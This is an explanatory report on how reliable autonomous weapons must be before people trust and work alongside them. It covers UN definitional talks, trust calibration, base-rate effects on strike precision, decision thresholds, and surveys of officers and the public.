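# How Reliable an Autonomous Weapon Must Be Before People Trust It and Work Alongside It

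## What reliability, trust and teaming mean for an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Countries already develop and use such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and some armed forces want their soldiers to work with intelligent machines as partners. Officers, engineers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how reliable a weapon must be before people will work with it in this way, and before they should.

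An operator whose unit has just received an armed drone must decide whether to send it out alone, over a road she cannot see, with permission to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there. The manufacturer tells her that the drone identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time, but she also needs to know which vehicles it was tested on, in what weather, and whether its errors were tanks it overlooked or ambulances it mistook for tanks. She needs to know how many real targets are on the road, too, because that affects how likely the drone is to be right when it fires. Even if she knew all this, she would still have to decide whether she is willing to depend on the drone.

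### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which conducts the talks, adopted a description of these weapons by consensus. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari considers the wording a mixed success.

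The Chair's 2025 draft described systems that "select and engage" a target. Whether to add "identify" was among the most contested points of that September's session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each function on the list gives a state another ground for arguing that its own weapon falls outside the category. For example, a state could argue that a drone does not identify a tank if a human has already told it what a tank looks like. The Chair later restored "identify" and added a subparagraph to address the fear that the word would narrow the scope, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under that subparagraph, which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon stays in the category even when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

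Sari's main objection is to the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, so a military weather station that supplies a missile battery with data would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The looser wording may take in a whole network of sensors that swap roles from one attack to the next, in which case people might not be able to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. This also matters to the operator. If a distant radar feeds her drone, she can learn little about the reliability of the whole weapon from a reliability figure for the drone's own camera.

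The consensus is also limited, because states have agreed on a description but not yet on a legal definition. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session, the Chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and that the text as a whole creates no new legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

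### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify weapons by the role a person plays in an attack. A person is in the loop when the weapon proposes a target and waits for approval before it attacks. A person is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when nobody supervises the attack or could intervene in time after launch, as when an operator chooses to send her drone out alone.

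These labels describe how people use a weapon in practice, whereas the Geneva text classifies weapons by what they can do. On the Chair's reading, a drone that can attack without approval would presumably count as autonomous even if its crew never let it do so.

People on the loop can also have very little control. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of human-machine teaming in the US military, describes how the Patriot missile defence system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile in Iraq on April 2, 2003. People were on the loop throughout, and the tactical director ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, that order was enough for it to fire a few seconds later, destroying the aircraft and killing the pilot.

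Conversely, a person who is out of the loop during the attack may have already decided much of what the weapon can do. The GGE on LAWS listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements as ways for humans to keep control. An operator who gives the drone twenty minutes over empty desert has delegated much less than one who gives it a night over a town.

### Reliability, accuracy and predictability

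Reliability is how often a system does what it should, under stated conditions and over a stated period. Suppose the drone flies 100 missions in dry daylight over one month and completes 92 of them without a failure of the engine, the radio link or the targeting software. Its reliability for missions of that kind is 92 percent, but that figure doesn't cover missions at night.

Accuracy is narrower than reliability. It is the share of the system's classifications, of both targets and non-targets, that are correct. If testers show the drone 1,000 vehicles and it classifies 950 correctly, its accuracy is 95 percent, whether the 50 errors were false alarms (an ambulance taken for a tank) or misses (a tank taken for a lorry). A drone can be very accurate and still be unreliable if it loses its radio link on every third flight.

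Predictability is how well the people who use a system can foresee what it will do, including its mistakes. A drone that always mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks is predictable, so its operator can ground it when it snows. If the same number of errors were spread across all weathers and vehicle types, the drone would be just as accurate, but the operator couldn't avoid the errors by grounding it in certain conditions.

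Each of these figures depends mostly on the stated conditions. Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations but was poor at handling people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. On a battlefield, the enemy is also deliberately trying to behave in ways the software handles poorly.

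Lawyers also treat reliability and predictability as separate demands. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, wants states to keep a requirement that a weapon's targeting functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts no number on "adequately". Weapons that keep learning in the field make this requirement especially hard to meet, because a drone that becomes more accurate with use no longer behaves as its operator had come to expect. According to Konaev and colleagues, the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks argue that this ability to adapt could itself undermine a soldier's trust.

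### Trust and its two failures

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to perform as it should. It can rise or fall even when the system stays the same. A common definition, from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), is slightly different. It treats trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers treat trust as an intention.

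The difference matters when researchers measure trust. Questionnaires record the attitudes people report, while an operator's decision to launch a drone shows whether she relies on it. Attitude and reliance can differ, since a soldier under orders may launch a weapon she thinks poorly of. Researchers have also used brain recordings and facial expressions, and Konaev and colleagues quote a review that found an "urgent need" to deal with the variance between measures. Researchers in two studies may both report a rise in trust after measuring quite different things.

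According to Lee and See, people rely on trust when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the machine impractical. An operator cannot fully inspect the targeting software before each mission, so her trust depends on her general disposition towards machines, the pressures of the moment, and her past experience with this weapon.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. If the drone performs well in open country and badly in towns, an operator with calibrated trust sends it over open country but not over towns. Overtrust means relying on the drone more than its performance warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less than its performance warrants. Lee and See call the corresponding failures misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject its capabilities.

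People who overtrust a machine show automation bias, which means they follow its advice when it is wrong or fail to act because it gave no warning. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both errors. The pilots missed 55 percent of the faults that the automation failed to flag. When it falsely reported an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal. More experienced pilots were less likely to notice automation failures. The group was small and used older, rule-based automation, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to machine learning. People may defer even more to a system they cannot follow, or they may refuse to trust it. In the Patriot case, investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", which their training and the air defence culture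 of the time had encouraged.

One form of undertrust is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. People tend to prefer human forecasts even where algorithms generally forecast better. They also tend to start with high expectations of an intelligent system, then overcorrect after its first mistakes and rate it as less reliable than it is. One early error may therefore reduce an operator's trust in the drone more than the error warrants.

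An operator who knows that her drone is too unreliable to use, and so doesn't use it, has well-calibrated trust in it. How reliable a weapon is, how far people trust it and how far they ought to trust it are separate questions, and evidence about one is not enough to answer the others.

### Teammate or tool

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task and each adjusts to what the other does. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, distinguish teaming from interaction, in which a person operates a machine through an interface and may make the decisions. Teaming is a partnership in which people and machines share an objective and communicate as they work.

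Designers commonly want a machine that works this way to be observable, predictable and directable. Observability means that the drone shows the operator its status, what it is looking at and what it is about to do. Predictability means that she can plan her own movements around what she expects from it. Directability means that she can redirect it or call it off, and that it can prompt her, for example to check a doubtful vehicle. A rifle needs very little of this because it does nothing between trigger pulls.

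A drone that flies off alone, out of radio contact, is hard to observe and impossible to direct, so the operator's original choice is hard to describe as teaming. A highly autonomous machine can still be part of a team. Chen and colleagues describe a form of teaming in which machines act very independently while humans stay heavily involved, because each has a distinct role that depends on the other's. A drone that scouts ahead, reports back and attacks within limits its operator can still change would fit that description much better than one that only returns with a list of what it has destroyed.

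Transparency does not make up for poor performance. Konaev and colleagues summarise simulations in which a robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, its reasoning and the likely outcome. However, they trusted it less when it made errors, and displaying this information did not reduce that loss of trust.

Researchers disagree about whether a weapon should be called a "teammate". Chen and colleagues hold that machines must now act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the intelligent systems of the day were "still largely tools and not true teammates", though they took the US military's ambition to change this seriously. Part of the disagreement is about capability, and progress may resolve it. Another part is about responsibility, which better engineering can't resolve,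 because a weapon can't answer for shooting the wrong person as a human teammate can. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Calling a weapon a teammate also carries a practical risk, because people might warm to it before it has proved reliable. The mule's human partners saw it as more human-like, likable and intelligent when it was reliable.

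### Distinction and the question of how much is enough

Distinction, a basic rule of the law of war, allows attacks to be directed only at military objectives and combatants, never at civilians or at fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The GGE on LAWS applied this rule to autonomous weapons in the December 2025 draft, which would also ban using such a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The draft does not give a required reliability as a percentage.

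Distinction requires judging a target's legal status, which the manufacturer's 95 percent does not measure. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone could correctly classify it as a bus both times and still attack it unlawfully the second time, because its legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC would therefore limit these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and would ban those that target people. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of violations.

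Konaev and colleagues listed the minimum standard of reliability for a human-machine team among the questions that research had yet to answer. People now give four answers. Some want the weapon to reach a stated level of accuracy before anyone uses it. Others ask only that it do better than a human would in its place. A third group holds that a weapon can be called reliable only for a particular use by a particular user. A fourth holds that no level of reliability is enough for a machine that decides whom to kill, or at least that no weapon is reliable enough yet.

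## What a figure such as 95 percent means when a weapon fires

Even if a manufacturer truthfully reports that its drone classifies 95 percent of vehicles correctly, most of the drone's strikes can be wrong when very few of the vehicles on the road are targets. An operator might misread the figure to mean that 95 of every 100 strikes will hit a real target. The drone's figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements of a real weapon.

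### Four outcomes of a decision to fire

Suppose the drone fires at everything it classifies as a target and at nothing else. Each vehicle it sees then leads to one of four outcomes.

| | Drone fires | Drone holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle is a target | Correct strike | Missed target |
| Vehicle is not a target | Wrong strike (false alarm) | Correct restraint |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the drone fires on, so it depends only on the top row. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the drone fires on, so it depends only on the bottom row. Precision is the share of strikes that hit real targets, so it depends on the left-hand column.

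A manufacturer can measure the detection rate by showing the drone a few hundred tanks, and the false-alarm rate by showing it a few hundred lorries and ambulances. Neither result depends on how many of each the testers happened to have. Precision does depend on the mix, so nobody can read it off a test unless the test had the same mix as the road. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a paper on systems that flag suspects in a population, gives the formula that connects the three. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, which is the share of all vehicles that are real targets:

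precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The top line counts the correct strikes, and the bottom line adds the wrong ones.

### Why precision falls when targets are rare

In this example, the drone has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and it flies over three roads with 10,000 vehicles on each.

| Share of vehicles that are targets | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Precision |
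|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| One in ten | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| One in a hundred | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The drone is 95 percent accurate on all three roads. On the last one, though, about five out of six strikes hit something that is not a target, because the drone strikes 495 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles and 95 of the 100 tanks. A drone that never fired would be 99 percent accurate on that road, because 99 percent of the vehicles there are harmless.

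A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if the drone found all 100 tanks, its precision would rise only from 16 to 17 percent. To bring precision back to 95 percent while still detecting 95 tanks, the manufacturer would have to cut wrong strikes from 495 to 5, a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Demonstrating a rate that low would also take a great many tests.

Alarm designers have long known about this problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that car collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, and that drivers dislike false warnings. In computer security, which has the same problem, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) puts the false-alarm rates of most machine-learning systems for detecting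 intruders at around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions reaching one in a thousand. The drone on the third road would need a false-alarm rate half that of those exceptions. However, recognising vehicles is a different task, and machine learning has advanced a lot since 2022, so these rates don't predict what a drone could achieve.

The operator partly controls which vehicles the weapon encounters. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that recognises 99 percent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it passed ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half of its strikes would hit buses. Trumbull suggests flying it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses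 are parked. The drone would then encounter few buses, so its precision would rise without any change to its software. Any bus it did strike would probably be empty, making the error far less grave.

Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with hardly any civilians, and expects their use to spread to a wider set of targets and surroundings. If that happens, a larger share of a weapon's strikes will be in error even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, because a smaller share of the objects it encounters will be real targets.

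### The Patriot's two errors in 41,000 flights

The Patriot missile defence system's record in Iraq in 2003 shows the effect in war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, one of them the shooting down of a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three crew members in total.

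Two errors in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, a tenth of the false-alarm rate the imaginary drone needed. This rate is only a rough guide, because some flights passed many Patriot units and others may have passed none. The Board thought there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per sighting may have been far lower. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements and called that rate unacceptable. That figure fits two out of eleven and means precision was about 82 percent.

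According to the Board, the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but not a sky with some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles through the same traffic, and the Patriots had hit them all and made the same two errors, their precision would have been 99.8 percent. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and the Board wanted it repaired. It also wanted safe corridors for returning planes. Like Trumbull's distance from schools, a corridor keeps the wrong objects away from the weapon.

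### Why a stricter setting doesn't remove errors

The manufacturer could also make the drone more cautious. Targeting software of this kind typically scores each vehicle on how much it resembles a target, and the drone fires if the score passes a threshold. But a lorry under a tarpaulin can score higher than a tank half hidden by trees. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains this problem with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. Any threshold between 10 and 40 will therefore misclassify some patients.

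Moving the threshold therefore trades one error for the other. In another of their examples, a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5 percent finds 80 of every 100 cancers but also sends 20 of every 100 healthy women for tests. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent finds 95 cancers but sends 50 healthy women for tests. A graph of the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to Swets and colleagues, these curves were first used to assess how well radar in the Second World War distinguished enemy planes from random interference.

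How much would caution cost the drone? Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the usual model, in which the scores of targets and non-targets form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For 95 and 5 percent, d′ is 1.64 + 1.64, or about 3.29. Keeping d′ fixed and moving only the threshold gives these results on the road with 100 targets among 10,000 vehicles:

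| False-alarm rate | Targets hit | Targets missed | Wrong strikes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.02% | 41 | 59 | 2 | 95% |

A threshold strict enough for 95 percent precision makes the drone miss 59 of the 100 tanks. The exact numbers are uncertain because real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes. Even so, a commander who demands very high precision from an unchanged detector has to accept that it will miss many targets, some of which may go on to kill people.

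Better evidence, unlike a stricter threshold, can reduce both misses and false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists used a checklist and a statistical estimate to help them read mammograms. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their detection rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. They could instead have kept the old detection rate and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 percent. A heat sensor that told running engines from cold ones might similarly reduce a drone's errors.

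A buyer needs the whole curve to see any of this, but often gets only one point on it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most of them measured performance at a fixed threshold or only on the top-ranked cases. They argue that developers should test forecasts across many thresholds and base rates.

### How certain the weapon should be before it fires

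Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the drone fires, it makes a wrong strike with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C(wrong strike). If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C(missed target). Firing has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C(wrong strike) < p × C(missed target)

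which rearranges to

p > C(wrong strike) / [C(wrong strike) + C(missed target)]

Elkan derived the general version of this rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The harm from each kind of error need not be measured in money, because only the ratio matters. An officer who wants 95 percent certainty before a weapon fires is treating a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a missed target, since 19 / (19 + 1) is 0.95. An officer who wants 99 percent is treating it as 99 times as bad.

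Elkan also points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50 percent. Unless someone changes the threshold, destroying an ambulance counts as no worse an error than overlooking a tank for a drone trained this way.

A warship's crew may not need to be very sure before firing at something closing fast over empty sea, because a wrong shot wastes an interceptor, while a missed missile could sink the ship. If they consider the miss nine times as bad, they should fire at anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being a missile, even though most such objects might be harmless. Near an airline route, a wrong shot could kill two hundred passengers. If that is as bad as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and if it is four times as bad, to 80 percent. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is 999 times as bad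 as letting a fighter go would want to be 99.9 percent sure that a person in a crowd is a fighter before firing.

Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, expressed as how many times likelier a target must be than a non-target to produce the evidence. If correct decisions again carry no penalty, the threshold is the number of non-targets per target multiplied by how many times worse it is to fire on a non-target than to miss a target. On the road with one target in a hundred, an officer who wants 95 percent certainty, or odds of 19 to 1, needs evidence that a tank is 99 × 19, or 1,881, times likelier to produce than a non-target is. In the diagnostic work that Swets and colleagues describe, thresholds in practice range from about one fifth to 5.

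A confidence score on the operator's screen can hide this. Suppose the software learned from equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles and now shows "95 percent". That score means a tank is 19 times as likely as another vehicle to produce this evidence, so on this road the real probability is 19 / (19 + 99), or 16 percent. If a strike requires 95 percent certainty, the screen would have to show about 99.95 percent. Elkan proves how to make this correction, assuming that the mix of vehicles has changed but that tanks and other vehicles still look as they did in training.

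The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling compared the formula with a threshold chosen by trying many values on the training data. The second method clearly did better on nine of twelve datasets, which covered subjects such as breast cancer and credit. Those who set a weapon's threshold would likewise need to check its results on realistic data.

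Finally, correct decisions in war are rarely free. A strike on a real tank in a busy street may kill bystanders, and adding that cost changes the rule to

p > C(wrong strike) / [C(wrong strike) + C(missed target) − C(correct strike)]

The required certainty rises as the harm from a correct strike approaches the harm from letting the target go. When the two harms are equal, the required certainty is 100 percent, and no improvement in the drone's ability to recognise tanks would justify firing.

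## The view that a weapon must reach a stated accuracy

An army buying the drone could forbid its units to launch it until it reaches a fixed level of accuracy. People who favour such a rule may disagree about the figure but still agree that a number is useful in several ways that a word like "adequate" isn't.

A required accuracy can be written into a contract. If the contract asks only for a drone that is "reliable enough for combat", the manufacturer and the army will argue after delivery about what that meant. If it asks for a drone that, by day and in open country, finds at least 95 percent of tanks and fires on no more than one harmless vehicle in 2,000, the manufacturer knows what to build and the army knows when it may reject the drone. A careful buyer would state both rates instead of a single accuracy figure.

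Testers can also use a stated accuracy to work out how much evidence they need. To be 95 percent confident that the drone classifies more than 95 percent of vehicles correctly, they can show it 59 vehicles, picked at random from the conditions in the contract, and pass it only if it gets every one right. A drone that was exactly 95 percent accurate would pass less than one time in 20, since 0.95 to the 59th power is about 0.049. For 99 percent accuracy they would need 299 vehicles without an error, and for a false-alarm rate below one in 2,000 they would need about 6,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. They can't design a test like this for "adequately reliable" until someone defines what counts as failing.

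A stated accuracy also helps the operator. If her instructors tell her to expect about five errors in every 100 vehicles, she has less reason to give up on the drone after its first mistake, as people tend to do with algorithms, and good reason to ground it if she counts 15. An inspector can check the test records against the figure, and a commander who launches a weapon that failed its test can't plead that it seemed good enough to him. Someone senior has to choose the figure in advance, and so has to decide how many missed tanks to accept for each ambulance spared, a decision that would otherwise fall to whoever is on duty.

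None of this establishes how high the required accuracy should be. One way to look for an answer is to ask the people who would have to work with the weapon.

### What officers at two war colleges said

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment on how precision and other features affect officers' trust in military AI. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran it in October 2023 with students at that college in Pennsylvania and at the Naval War College in Rhode Island. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these students, most of whom were between 36 and 55. Nearly 100 gave usable answers.

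He used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers developed a taste for because it separates the effects of many features at once. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Every description combined nine attributes, and a computer picked the level of each at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection, relaying communications or protection
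- the precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- the autonomy (manual, mixed control or full)
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of American soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- the regulation (none, domestic or international)
- another country that had adopted the technology, such as China or France

After each description, the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and averaged them over all descriptions that shared a given level.

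| Level in the description | Mean trust | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | .70 | .67–.73 |
| Substantial precision | .62 | .59–.65 |
| Moderate precision | .59 | .56–.63 |
| Mixed human and machine control | .68 | .65–.71 |
| Full autonomy | .59 | .56–.62 |
| International regulation | .67 | .64–.70 |
| Highest number of civilians killed | .47 | .43–.50 |

Officers trusted more precise systems more, which fits the view that a weapon must reach a stated accuracy, but the effect was small. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by .11, less than half a point on the original five-point scale, and most of that gain came between substantial and maximum precision. Even the moderately precise systems scored on the trusting side of neutral. If the officers had shared a minimum precision below which they refused to trust a system, trust should have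 dropped sharply somewhere in this range, and it didn't. Each officer might still have had a personal minimum, because an average over 100 different minimums can look like a gradual increase.

Giving a drone full autonomy lowered officers' trust about as much as reducing its precision did. Trust was .09 lower under full autonomy than under mixed control, and the combination of full autonomy with strikes lowered it by .12. If a manufacturer raised its drone's precision from moderate to maximum but also removed human control, officers might trust it no more than before.

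Civilian deaths mattered far more than either. The worst death tolls cut trust by .31 compared with descriptions in which at most two civilians had died, almost three times the effect of precision. The computer set precision and deaths independently, so an officer could read about a maximally precise system that had killed many civilians, and Lushenko concedes that some combinations were unrealistic. Even so, when officers knew both how often a system was right and how many people it had killed, they gave much more weight to the deaths. A requirement that specifies only precision leaves out the factor these officers reacted to most strongly.

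### Where "above 95 percent" comes from

Lushenko also asked the officers to explain their ratings in their own words. One officer, commenting on strike systems with no human to hold accountable, wrote, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an essay for a general audience, quotes the remark as consistent with other respondents' comments, and the 2026 article quotes it again. The figure therefore comes from one officer's comment about one kind of system. The officer did not ask for 95 percent from a reconnaissance drone, or from a strike drone whose operator could answer for its mistakes.

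The experiment could hardly have produced the figure by itself. The 2026 article calls the three levels moderate, substantial and maximum without giving percentages, but it says that they replicate the scale in an earlier survey of the American public. That survey, reported in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), defined moderate precision as being correct 85 percent of the time, substantial as 90 percent and maximum as 99 percent, although one passage in the 2023 paper gives the maximum as 95. If the officers saw the 85, 90 and 99 percent definitions, none of them rated a system that was 95 percent correct. Their ratings would then show that they trust a 99 percent correct system more than a 90 percent correct one, which is consistent with a threshold of 95, a threshold of 92 or no threshold.

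The remark is also hard to turn into a requirement because "precision above 95 percent accuracy" treats precision and accuracy as one quantity, and the two can differ widely when targets are rare. An army that wanted to write the officer's figure into a contract would first have to ask which one the officer meant. Kreps and colleagues made a similar conflation in their definition of substantial precision, which equates a system that produces 10 percent false positives with one that is correct 90 percent of the time.

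It is also unclear what sort of decision the officers had in mind. Lushenko's 2024 essay describes the survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 article describes it as a study of AI in strategic decisions, such as those made in a war room. The scenario asked officers to imagine that Army forces "adopt a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". That sounds much more like field equipment than software that advises a president, so the earlier description seems to fit better. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and he invites scholars who doubt this to repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Even if the survey is about the battlefield, its averages cover communications relays as well as weapons that strike.

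Some officers seemed unlikely to be satisfied by any accuracy figure. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future. Another thought that AI should never have the final say on whether to go ahead.

### Cadets and soldiers elsewhere

If soldiers are to set the required accuracy, it will depend on which soldiers are asked. In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

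This could mean that the cadets understand the technology better, or that they have not yet had to explain a wrong strike. Lushenko rules out misplaced optimism as the reason. A required accuracy based on the cadets' preferences would be lower than one based on their future commanders' preferences, and the survey does not show which group is right about the errors a weapon should be allowed.

In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy about whether they would deploy in a team with robots. The scenarios varied in how independently the robot could act.

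When a human controlled every function, only 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about force within set areas, 51.7 percent would still deploy. For a fully autonomous robot, 41.9 percent in the Navy, 48.2 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force were at least somewhat unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt describe this group as a majority, though it was just under half by their own figures for the three services. Only 13.2 percent were fully willing.

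The Australian cadets were also asked how much various benefits of autonomous systems mattered to them. Between 83 and 89 percent rated the potential to reduce harm to their own forces, to allies and to civilians as important, while only 26.5 percent said the same of lower costs. Harm to civilians depends on the weapon's false-alarm rate, but also on how often it fires and how many civilians are nearby, so a cadet can want less harm without requiring a particular accuracy.

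Two smaller or less direct studies support the same conclusion. Lushenko reports that a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers judging AI at every level of war weigh largely the same factors as the American officers he studied. He also describes a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, and the drones had human pilots at a distance, so the study did not test trust in a machine's judgement. But the controllers' preference depended on the danger to the troops, which a single required accuracy would not take into account.

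The answers differ again when researchers don't mention precision first. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) put open questions to twelve employees of the research company Sonalysts who had military backgrounds and experience of command and control. When asked what would lead them to trust an autonomous teammate, three wanted to understand how it reached its decisions, two mentioned a history of good performance, and two wanted it to signal when a problem lay outside its competence. Erratic behaviour and surprises would damage their trust.

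No accuracy figure appears among the themes. Twelve people are too few to be conclusive, but their answers are a reason for caution about surveys that list precision as an attribute. Officers who see the word nine times in a row will consider it, even though they might not have raised it themselves.

### How the public responds to error rates

Surveys of civilians state the error rates more explicitly, although civilians will not operate the weapon. In October 2022, Kreps and colleagues asked 1,008 Americans about AI in armed drones, cars, surgery, policing and social media. Raising a system's accuracy from 85 to 99 percent increased trust by about 0.37 points on a five-point scale, while raising it from 85 to 90 percent increased trust by less than 0.1 points.

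Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised the officers' ratings by 0.44 points on the same scale, so soldiers and civilians seem to respond to precision to a similar degree. They differ more over control. Moving from mixed control to full autonomy lowered ratings by about 0.15 points among the public and 0.36 among the officers. Part of that gap may exist because the public was mostly rating things other than weapons.

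In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) varied the error rates in a choice between two weapons. They told 999 Americans about a United Nations force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would pick the target, or an autonomous one. Some respondents learned nothing about the risk that either drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. Others learned that the risk was the same for both drones, or that it was modestly or much higher for the remote-controlled one.

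With no information about risk, only 7 percent of people chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high among those told that the risks were equal, though this result did not hold in every statistical check. A modest advantage for the autonomous drone multiplied the odds by another ten, which implies that roughly six in ten people chose it. A much bigger advantage made no significant further difference.

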